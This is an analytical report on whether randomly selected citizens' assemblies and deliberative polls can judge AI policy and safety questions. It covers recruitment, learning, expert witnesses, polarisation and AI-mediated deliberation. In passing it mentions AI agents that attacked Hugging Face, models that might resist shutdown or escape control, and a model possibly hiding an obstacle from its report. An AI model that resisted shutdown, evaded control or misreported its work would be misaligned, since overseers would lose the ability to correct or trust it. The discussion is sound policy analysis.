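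Ordinary citizens therefore have no reserved place on the main official AI bodies described here. Civil society groups can speak for some citizens, but they usually send specialists who already have a position. Relying on specialists makes sense when a body only judges whether a safety test works, but less so when it also advises on how much risk to accept, as the EU's advisory forum may.

A panel with lay seats still needs a way to choose who fills them. Park and Thacher warned that other cities could not rely on Cambridge's method because it depended on the official who picked the members. A mayor who wanted AI companies to invest in the city could choose nine residents who were unlikely to object. Choosing members at random would remove that power, but Park and Thacher expected randomly chosen citizens to defer to scientists unless some had experience standing up to experts.

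## Randomly selected assemblies and what their members learn

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls choose their members by lottery, so a mayor can't fill them with people who are unlikely to object. They give people who have never studied AI some hours or days to learn about it with experts on hand. Most of the evidence suggests that participants learn something. But organisers have mainly asked them how people, companies and governments should use AI, and no organiser in the cases described below asked whether anyone can keep it under control.

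### From the invitation to the report

Two assemblies on AI show how the method works. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024), a report from Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, describes a panel of 60 citizens who met in Brussels over three weekends early that year. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

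Organisers begin by writing to randomly selected people. The Swiss organisers got 7,000 addresses from the national statistics office. The Belgian organisers sent 16,200 letters to people in a commercial database of about three million residents, so most Belgians had no chance of being invited.

The organisers then hold a second lottery among the volunteers and adjust the odds so that the final group resembles the population. In Switzerland, people with a university-level degree made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the final group. About 17% of the volunteers with a degree got a seat, compared with 28% of the rest.

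To help people accept the invitation, the Belgian organisers paid each member €320, which was less than €8 an hour if each of the six days lasted seven hours. They also arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to anyone who lived more than 100 km away. All 60 members turned up, and only three later dropped out.

Members start with a briefing. On the first day in Lausanne, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works and what it takes to build, and two members of parliament discussed regulation. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and experts then answered the members' questions. Its organisers left technical descriptions of AI out of the discussions because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological".

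Members do most of their work in small groups, with facilitators and further visits from experts. The Swiss members sorted their concerns into eight clusters and cut these to five issues. They spent the last day drafting proposals, which the organisers edited on a large screen in front of them. In Belgium, experts commented on the draft during the final weekend. The members then voted on whether to include each message in the report to the government, and almost all of them approved every one.

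James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, introduced deliberative polls in the 1990s. They have the same elements, but surveys before and after replace the joint report. In-person polls typically involve 200 to 300 people. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes software that now runs such discussions by video, manages the speaking queue and prompts quiet participants to talk. The paper cites a Finnish experiment in which opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person, on an ordinary video call or on this platform. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong built the platform, but the comparison is fairly convincing because the Finnish researchers randomly assigned people to the three formats.

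### Who accepts and who declines

Few people accept an invitation to join an assembly. In Belgium, 1,170 people volunteered, or 7.2% of those invited. In Switzerland, 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI that came with the invitation, but only 177 of them, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days.

The EPFL AI Center blames tight deadlines and the technical subject, which may have put off people who did not feel familiar with AI. If so, an assembly on AI tends to lose the people who know least about it, and the second lottery can't bring them back. Organisers can weight the draw by age or education because the census records them, but no official record covers how many people find AI intimidating.

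The Swiss questionnaire gives a little evidence about who drops out between answering the letter and volunteering. People who placed themselves well to the right politically made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of those who volunteered. The final group also voted more regularly than would be expected of a purely random sample. Nothing is known about the roughly 6,300 people who did not reply.

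Belgium tried to correct for this by sending half its letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, but ten of the 60 members had not completed upper secondary school, short of the target of about 13. At the outset, members agreed almost unanimously that AI had many useful applications, with an average score of 4.9 out of 5, so the panel probably contained few thorough sceptics.

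For *Explaining Non-Participation in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2017), the Belgian political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed people who had declined invitations to earlier assemblies. Some had scheduling conflicts or preferred to focus on their private lives. Others felt incapable of contributing, disliked public meetings, had given up on politics, or expected the assembly to have no effect. Money and childcare help with scheduling conflicts but do little about the other reasons. People who stay at home because they expect politicians to ignore the assembly may well be right, and they are reasoning much as Downs's voters do.

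Michael Neblo and colleagues found more enthusiasm in the United States. In *Who Wants to Deliberate – And Why?* (2010), they asked large national samples whether they would like to take part in a discussion, and actually invited some people to talk with their member of Congress online. Many more people were willing than sceptics had predicted, and willingness was highest among those less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. An assembly may therefore attract people who would never speak at a hearing. But an online conversation with a member of Congress takes much less time than four days in Lausanne, and people who want to question a politician may have no wish to hear about AI.

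### Whether members have a reason to study

Suppose an assembly of 41 people decides by majority, and the other 40 members vote as if they were tossing coins. One member's vote decides the result if the others split 20–20, and the chance of that is

(40 choose 20) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.125, or 12.5%.

Suppose also that the government has a 5% chance of adopting the advice, and keep the other numbers from the earlier example. Forty hours of study make the member ten percentage points more likely to choose the better side, and the better policy is worth $10,000 to her. Her selfish return is then

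0.125 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $10,000 ≈ $6,

while the study costs her $800.

As with the nine-member panel, a tiny amount of concern for others explains why she would study, while self-interest does not. If she cares about each of 340 million fellow citizens a millionth as much as about herself, her return from studying rises to more than $2,100, and she would break even at less than half a millionth.

Assuming that the others toss coins overstates the chance of a tie, because many proposals are popular or unpopular from the start. If each of the other members has a 70% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie falls to about 0.4% and the selfish return falls to 19 cents. The member would then have to care about her fellow citizens about 12 millionths as much as about herself, which is still very little. In Belgium, where nearly everyone approved every message, no single vote affected the outcome.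 The calculation leaves out the greater influence a member has earlier on, when she persuades the people at her table or suggests the wording of a proposal.

The stipend gives members a reason to attend but not to study, since a Belgian member who daydreamed through all three weekends would have received the same €320. But once she is in the room, she has already given up the time, so listening takes only the effort of paying attention. Even a completely selfish member should listen if she would accept less than $6 for that effort. This is probably the most important way an assembly changes the calculation, since time is most of what people give up to learn about AI. Members may also feel a duty to the people they represent, or want to avoid looking foolish when they speak.

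Other citizens may not even hear that the assembly took place. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. The members wrote in their report that they were surprised by how little interest the media showed.

### What participants learn

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. Gelauff and colleagues report that participants in later polls have often learned too.

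For AI, the most detailed scores come from a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices that Meta organised with Stanford in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the results for 319 Americans, who answered five multiple-choice questions before and after the forum.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
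| What it means for a language model to "hallucinate" (state something false as if it were true) | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

People learned what the terms meant, but not much about how AI works. The gain on the last question could easily be chance. The lab also surveyed a control group that didn't take part in the forum, but it doesn't report that group's knowledge scores. Some of the smaller gains might therefore have appeared without the forum, since people sometimes look up the answers to survey questions, but this is unlikely to explain a gain of 28 points.

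These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a short forum could prepare citizens for the safety dispute. A person who doesn't know how models learn can hardly judge whether more training would remove an unwanted goal. But the agenda was about glasses, so the organisers had little reason to teach how models learn, and participants had little time to learn it. Gelauff and colleagues give the scheduled time in small groups as five hours, but the 600 people assigned to a group, in the US and in a parallel forum in India, spent an average of about 1.7 hours there.

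The forum also reduced the number of people without an opinion. Before it, 15% of the Americans could not or would not say whether AI glasses should choose what to record and then ask the wearer's permission. Afterwards 4% gave no answer, while the average rating hardly changed. Some of those who began to answer had probably formed a real view. Others may have felt they ought to have one after several hours, which would make their answers what Converse called non-attitudes.

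It is hard to tell which part of the process people learn from. They read a briefing, watch videos, hear experts and talk to one another. At the Stanford forum, 57% of the Americans also put questions to a chatbot that answered only from the briefing. Enthusiasts value discussion most, but it can spread mistakes as well as facts. Under the guidelines for deliberative polls, moderators should not correct false statements, and the online platform doesn't check facts either, so a group may not learn of a mistake until the session with experts.

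Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a small Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. They reported in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) that the jurors' views changed mostly while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion. This suggests that reading and listening matter more than talking, but a jury of about a dozen people is weak evidence, and the study was about opinions, not knowledge.

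A larger experiment suggests that people learn more when they expect a discussion. For *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics* (2011), Kevin Esterling, Neblo and David Lazer randomly assigned constituents of 12 members of Congress to receive background reading on immigration and an online session with their representative, the reading alone, or neither. People in the sessions became better informed, mainly because they paid more attention to immigration outside the experiment. Their prior knowledge of politics made no difference.

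This is some of the best evidence that a forum can give people a reason to learn as well as facts. Someone who is going to question her representative next week has a use for the information. However, facts about immigration policy are easy to look up. A member of an AI assembly who went home and looked up whether safety tests can be trusted would find experts contradicting each other.

### Warmer feelings towards AI

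The Belgian and Swiss organisers measured members' attitudes but do not report testing their knowledge. In both countries, members ended up more favourable to AI. The Belgians' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Belgian organisers had no control group and rightly say that the figures apply only to the people who took part.

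The Belgian scores are also hard to reconcile with what the members wrote. Their average agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 out of 5, yet the report they approved warns of higher unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they thought good policy would prevent these harms, or perhaps a few questionnaire scores are a poor measure of what people have concluded after six days.

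At the Stanford forum, where participants talked about what AI glasses might do for them, the share of Americans who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. The audience at Harvard moved in the opposite direction after an hour with Soares, who argued that AI could kill everyone. The Belgians, like the Stanford participants, had started with AI's uses, trying out applications in health, the media and other fields. People may have learned something true each time, but which side of AI they saw probably affected how they felt about it afterwards.

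### What organisers have asked about AI

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian deliberative poll on public services, the earliest of the AI cases considered here. A common weakness of control groups is that people who agree to deliberate may differ from people who only fill in surveys. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the researchers addressed this by comparing two groups that had both deliberated, but on different topics.

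Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in the US and India on AI agents. It involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, while most of the other cases had a single organiser or sponsor. The table compares all the cases, with hours given as scheduled time in small groups.

| Case | Question | People and time | Evidence of learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
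| Norway, 2022 | Should public bodies use AI in placing refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions? | 224 people, 4.3 hours, including other topics | Participants learned about the three uses | More support for using AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | How should AI develop in Europe, what are the risks and opportunities, and what should come first in the next five years? | 60 people, six days | No test reported | Nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them |
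| Switzerland, 2025 | What should society and politicians do about AI? Members chose the issues | 40 people, four days | No test reported | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for human-made work |
| US and India, 2025 | How should companies develop and deploy AI agents? | 503 people, 2.5 hours | No scores in Stanford's summary | Support for low-risk uses, and openness to riskier ones with safeguards |
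| US, 2025 | What may AI glasses record, and who should decide how people use them? | 319 people, five hours | Better on definitions than on how AI works | 86% wanted the wearer to control recording |

All five cases are about the uses of AI, people's rights, or what society should do as AI spreads. The same is true of a deliberative poll that tested proposals from a Colorado law on 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI such as chatbots. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

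None of these six assemblies asked its members about any of the four disputed technical questions, on unintended goals, training, tests and the speed of progress. Gelauff and colleagues give a wider list of 54 online deliberations with at least 100 participants up to December 2025. Eleven name AI in their topic, such as AI in high schools, AI and health, or AI in public legal aid, but none of the topics mentions losing control of AI. These topic labels are only a few words long, so a deliberation could have included a session on safety that its label doesn't mention. Other assemblies also exist, including one in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah, which Rose mentions without describing what they discussed.

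A report from Edinburgh calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, but the event behind it is not counted here as a randomly selected assembly. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the event as a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university doesn't mention choosing them by lottery, and people who attend because of their jobs already have a reason to know about AI.

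Citizens may be interested in such questions even when they are not raised. In the Swiss survey, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Yet the assembly devoted a whole issue to work and none to loss of control. Its closest proposal was for an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards and good practice. In their preamble, the members also asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

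One possible reason for this is that members had one day to write proposals that Swiss politicians or organisations could carry out, and retraining workers is easier to describe in a sentence than preventing a foreign company's model from escaping control. Another is that members could build only on what they had heard, and both experts named in the programme spoke in general terms about AI and the transition it brings. The briefing may have shaped the proposals in other ways. One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, and its first example of a possible recipient is EPFL.

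Even proposals about ordinary uses of AI can depend on the technical dispute. The Belgian panel wanted people to keep ultimate responsibility in war, and to be able to step in at any point in a decision that AI helps to make. Participants in the forum on AI agents were more willing to let an agent handle medical or financial matters if it had to ask for approval before completing an action. These are reasonable views about who should be in charge, but they assume that an AI system will stop and wait for a person when its makers have told it to, and experts disagree about whether that will remain true of more capable systems.

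## Limits of assemblies on technical questions

If an organiser asked an assembly whether people can keep advanced AI under control, the members would depend heavily on their witnesses, since few could check a claim about training or testing themselves. The witnesses would also disagree about which of them deserved to be there.

### Who writes the question and picks the witnesses

Organisers can influence an assembly's result through the question they set. The UK's 2020 climate assembly was asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, which took the target for granted. Similarly, asking which safety tests companies should run before they release a model assumes that they will keep releasing models, and asking how long a pause should last assumes that there should be one.

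*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* compares the Irish Citizens' Assembly, where experts spoke in person, with a Dutch online exercise in which more than 10,000 people assessed climate policies using experts' estimates of their effects. The setting and the roles organisers gave the experts influenced which options remained under consideration.

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) is the closest study of witnesses. It covers three citizens' juries, which are small assemblies, on wind farms in Scotland. The juries had 47 members in total, and each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one "neutral" witness who explained the background. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, none of whom was a woman. One witness sat on the project's own board and took part because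 the organisers could find nobody else.

People complained about bias even though each side had the same number of witnesses. Jurors found the witness who was meant to be neutral helpful, but they and other witnesses doubted his neutrality. In interviews afterwards, the witnesses all thought their own evidence was sound and their opponents' was not. Four of the seven also doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available, although several had found the jurors' questions tougher than they expected.

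Balance would be harder for AI because the two sides disagree about who is an expert. Safety researchers made up 9% of the specialists in Field's survey. If an organiser drew five witnesses at random from such a group, there would be a 62% chance that none studied AI safety, and worried researchers could then reasonably say that the panel didn't know the subject. If the organiser invited two people who expect a catastrophe and two who dismiss one, a sceptic could object that this made a minority view look like half the field. Even a contributor to the International AI Safety Report might not seem neutral, because Bengio chaired that report and has taken a side.

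The most promising remedy is to let members choose their own experts. In 2016, a South Australian jury of about 350 people considering the nuclear industry picked its witnesses from a list of 200 names, 40 of which jurors had added. Members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly also chose their experts as far as possible. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a survey experiment designed to test whether other citizens trust the experts' information more when they know that members chose the experts.

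However, newcomers may not know whom they need to hear, or may choose people who already agree with them. For example, a member who has never heard of instrumental convergence won't ask for a witness on it. Organisers in Victoria and New South Wales partly solved this by choosing the first day's speakers and letting jurors choose later ones. An AI assembly could do the same, with each side of the dispute nominating some of the first speakers. It should also publish how it chose them, since *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, 2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers had selected experts.

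### Whether discussion makes people more extreme

Even with good witnesses, members may lead one another to the wrong conclusion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who discuss an issue with like-minded people usually end up with a more extreme version of their original view. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and some adjust their opinions to fit in.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, describes an experiment in Colorado. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

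These groups were like-minded by design, and they lacked the balanced briefing and trained moderators of a deliberative poll. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured whether each group's average moved towards the nearer end (polarisation) or away from it (moderation). They found that groups did not polarise routinely or strongly, and that overall they tended slightly to moderate.

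Fishkin was one of the researchers, so he was judging his own method, but others have found similar results. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a large experiment in which organisers randomly assigned people to groups to discuss US fiscal policy. The changes in opinion did not fit Sunstein's pattern.

Fishkin's best-known US test brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, reports that experts from both parties had vetted their briefing. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. This is good evidence that the whole process works, but it doesn't show how much the moderators, the briefing and the mixture of people each contributed.

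Group averages can also hide many changes of opinion. If half the people at a table move from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half move from 0.6 to 0.4, everyone has changed sides, but the average and the spread stay the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments, which rearranges opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss.

Random selection alone wouldn't guarantee a mixed discussion of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. A randomly chosen table of ten people would have a 43% chance of including no one with this view. An assembly of 60 would have about five people who held it, so organisers who surveyed members in advance could put one at nearly every table.

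### Evidence that is new or secret

The Dutch climate assembly lasted from January to September 2025. An AI assembly held in the same months of 2026 would have started well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and finished in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. By the end, companies would have replaced the models that witnesses described in the spring. A shorter assembly would reduce this problem, but people who spent a few hours at Stanford's forum learned little about how AI models learn.

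Organisers can keep evidence more up to date without starting again. In the Scottish juries, witnesses answered leftover questions by email between the two meetings. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council that can call a new assembly when a subject needs one. Members could also make their advice conditional, for example by saying that a company should delay releasing any model that resists being switched off in independent tests. That advice would still apply to models developed after the assembly met.

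Secrecy is harder to deal with, because much of the evidence about the newest models is held inside the companies and some of it would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards or details of how it could help someone make a biological weapon. Two of the projects that Roberts and colleagues examined livestreamed their sessions, which gives witnesses a reason to be accurate, but no one could safely present hazardous evidence that way.

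The US federal grand jury shows that ordinary citizens can handle secret evidence. Its 16 to 23 members, drawn from the local population, hear evidence in private and decide whether to charge a suspect, and the law forbids them to disclose what they heard. An AI assembly could hold some closed sessions on similar terms. But prosecutors largely control what grand jurors hear, and grand jurors nearly always approve the charge. If an AI company controlled the secret evidence, assembly members might approve its model just as readily, and other citizens could not check their reasons.

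### What governments do with the report

A government can also ignore an assembly's advice, even after promising not to, as with France's climate convention. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. They met between October 2019 and June 2020, and he promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations.

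Macron accepted 146 of the members' 149 proposals. The three he rejected included a lower speed limit on motorways. In February 2021, the members met again to judge the government's response and gave its treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10. The next month, the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals.

These figures differ so much partly because Macron counted what he agreed to, while Reporterre counted what the government then did. People also disagree about when a weakened proposal counts as adopted. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, which a government supporter could call a success and a convention member a broken promise. Any simple count also gives minor proposals the same weight as those that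 would cut emissions a great deal, and includes measures the government might have taken anyway.

Advice on AI could easily cause the same dispute. If an assembly asked for independent tests before every release and the government arranged voluntary tests by firms chosen by the companies, both sides could claim to be right. A duty to reply makes it harder to drop a proposal quietly. In German-speaking Belgium, politicians have to discuss an assembly's recommendations publicly and explain why they reject any of them. They can still reject recommendations, but citizens can see which ones and judge the reasons.

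### Whether anyone outside the room learns

An assembly could still be useful if it informed other voters, as Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has tried to do since 2010. About 20 randomly selected voters spend several days studying a ballot measure and questioning campaigners from both sides. They then write a short statement of the main facts and the best arguments for and against, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

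The political scientists John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch, with colleagues, tested these statements in an online experiment before the 2012 election. Voters who read the statement on a measure about corporate tax refunds did better than a control group on nine of ten factual items and answered about twice as many correctly. This is strong evidence that the statement can inform people who read it, at least long enough to answer a survey. The effect on the whole electorate must have been much smaller, because only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review by election day.

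Reading such a statement takes far less time than studying the subject. If reading it for five minutes improved an unselfish voter's choice as much as an hour of checking experts did in the earlier example, she would gain the same $28 for $1.67 worth of her time.

A citizens' panel's statement on AI might not help a voter much. The Oregon panels mostly explain what a measure would do and cost, which they can usually learn from officials. Even so, Roberts and colleagues report that the organisers had particular trouble finding neutral witnesses, and that campaigners questioned the neutrality of those they found. A panel on AI could report the settled facts, but it could only summarise the disagreement over whether people will keep control of more capable models. That summary would still be worth reading for someone who had never heard the arguments.

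### AI systems that look for common ground

Reading a statement doesn't give other voters a say in what it contains. Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which organisers struggle to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider whether AI could make this easier. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they focus on the Habermas Machine, a system that several of them helped to build and test in 2024. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and it works as follows:

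1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what she wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows members the winner or a few of the best.
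5. Members rank the statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

In the 2024 experiments, people supported the system's statements more than those written by human mediators. The system wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. But when the system revised its statements in response to criticism, it gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues add that people may struggle to trust a statement when they can't see how a language model produced it.

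A group can become less divided without knowing more. Tessler and colleagues' AI system builds its statements from the members' own opinions, so a fact that none of them knows is unlikely to appear. In the Searchlight poll, only 28% of Americans knew how a chatbot produces an answer. At that rate, about one in five randomly chosen groups of five would have no member who knew this. In the other groups, a shared mistake might be easier to agree on than the truth. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also supply trustworthy information, but that is a different task from finding wording everyone can accept.

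Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, think AI should help citizens deliberate but not make judgements for them. They warn of biased training data, overreliance on AI, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also point out that understanding other people's views takes time, and that rushing this would lose much of the value of deliberation.

### Agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

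Other researchers want to save citizens that time by sending an AI agent in their place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews a user and keeps a record of her views. The agent can join discussions while she is away, write an opinion in her name and rank the statements that other agents propose. She can correct it at any time, and each week she receives an email with something it has done for her to review.

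Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents often expressed the language model's views instead of the user's. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, where 1 would mean the same content. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". If millions of citizens sent agents like these, many of the agents could make the same mistake.

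*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation more directly. In the study, 746 Americans divided budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person spoke for herself in one discussion with four AI agents that played other people. For another discussion, an agent interviewed her and spoke in her place. People's own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

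So people can change their minds almost as much when an agent represents them. But these participants rated each discussion as it happened, so they were presumably following it, whereas a HABERMOLT user may not know that a discussion has taken place. The study had no comparison group that only answered twice, so some of the shift could be the random answering that Converse described. A person can also move money from one priority to another without understanding either better.

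In separate tests with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Its influence also depended on the language model behind it. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might therefore get more than an equal say.

Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents could also discuss information that companies and governments can't readily share. This might get around secrecy, but a citizen would then take a position on evidence she had never seen. She couldn't check whether her agent had weighed it as she would, and the agent might run on a model made by one of the companies under discussion.

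Sending an agent could also remove a strong reason to learn about an issue. People who expected to question their member of Congress about immigration paid more attention to the subject beforehand, but someone represented by an agent has no such conversation to prepare for. Neither study of agents reports testing what people knew, so it is unclear whether the people represented learn anything. Researchers could find out by asking the same factual questions of people who took part themselves, people who sent an agent and people who did neither.

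## Which questions citizens should decide

Many of an assembly's difficulties with AI arise when its members have to judge technical claims. An obvious remedy is to ask members only about values and leave the technical questions to specialists.

### Citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour like this in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). His argument has roughly four premises:

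1. Citizens are equals, so each should have an equal say in choosing the society's aims.
2. Working out how to achieve those aims takes specialised knowledge that most citizens have good reason not to acquire.
3. Citizens can choose aims sensibly without most of that knowledge.
4. Citizens can make sure that experts pursue the chosen aims and not their own.

If all four conditions hold, citizens can leave safety tests to specialists without giving up any authority, just as a taxi passenger can choose the destination without driving.

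Few supporters of democracy would reject the first premise, although it leaves open whether people in other countries count. The second is close to Downs's view. The third is weaker when applied to AI. A voter might want AI to cure diseases without any risk that people lose control of it. Whether she can have both is a technical question, and if she can't, she has to choose between them.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher describes a way to divide such decisions between citizens and specialists. He imagines people who first learn what each line of research might offer and what others need from it. Specialists then estimate the chances of success, and the group uses those estimates to choose. He meant this as an ideal for judging real decisions, and he warned against putting research to a vote of uninformed people. The method needs usable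 estimates, but specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to 99%.

The fourth premise is the furthest from current practice. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. Setting such a threshold partly means deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the companies are choosing some of the aims as well as the means.

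Christiano has since argued that people with overlapping knowledge can keep experts honest. A legislator's adviser may be unable to do a specialist's research but still know enough to notice when the specialist is pushing his own agenda. Few people with that knowledge of AI are independent of AI companies.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Even independent experts may be unable to leave value judgments to others. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

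A company deciding whether to release an AI model can err by releasing a dangerous one or by holding back a safe one. In a hypothetical example, testers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and can choose between two pass marks.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Strict | 2 of 100 | 450 of 900 |

The strict mark prevents eight more dangerous releases than the lenient mark but also holds back 270 more safe models. It is the better choice only if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 34 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Safety tests can't measure that ratio, which depends on how people weigh harm to accident victims against harm to patients whom a delayed model might have helped. A tester who picks the lenient mark because other companies use it is still taking a position on the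 ratio.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In the example, the testers would publish the table, and citizens or their representatives would choose the row. This preserves much of the division of labour. Rudner had anticipated the reply, though, and argued that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. Of the 730 models that pass the lenient mark, 10 (1.4%) are dangerous. A tester who reports that figure for a real model has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough.

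Heather Douglas added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make such choices long before they report anything. Her best-known example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. AI testers face the same problem when a model leaves a known obstacle out of its report, because someone has to decide whether it was hiding the obstacle or being brief. If testers treat every doubtful case as harmless, citizens will see a table that already favours release.

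In Douglas's view, values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but they must never take the place of evidence. Wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is, and a vote can't establish whether training has removed an unwanted goal. Citizens could, however, decide how many safe models they would hold back to prevent one dangerous release. Expert testers would still interpret the evidence, but they would apply the citizens' standard to doubtful cases and publish how the results would change if they had classified those cases differently.

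Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, sketches an institution along these lines. A hundred randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. AI companies, research groups and members of the public would draft "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and the group would choose three. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behaved.

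Three months is far longer than the AI assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland had. But before the citizens chose, the center would also make sure that no draft posed "undue risks," and which risks are undue is one of the questions citizens are supposed to answer.

### The people who bear the risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue for citizen authority by criticising their own field, the study of threats to human survival. They say its leading approach treats failing to reach advanced technology as a catastrophe in itself, which makes stopping a dangerous invention look almost as bad as extinction. People with other values might think stopping is sensible, and Cremer and Kemp see no good reason to ignore those people when their future is at stake.

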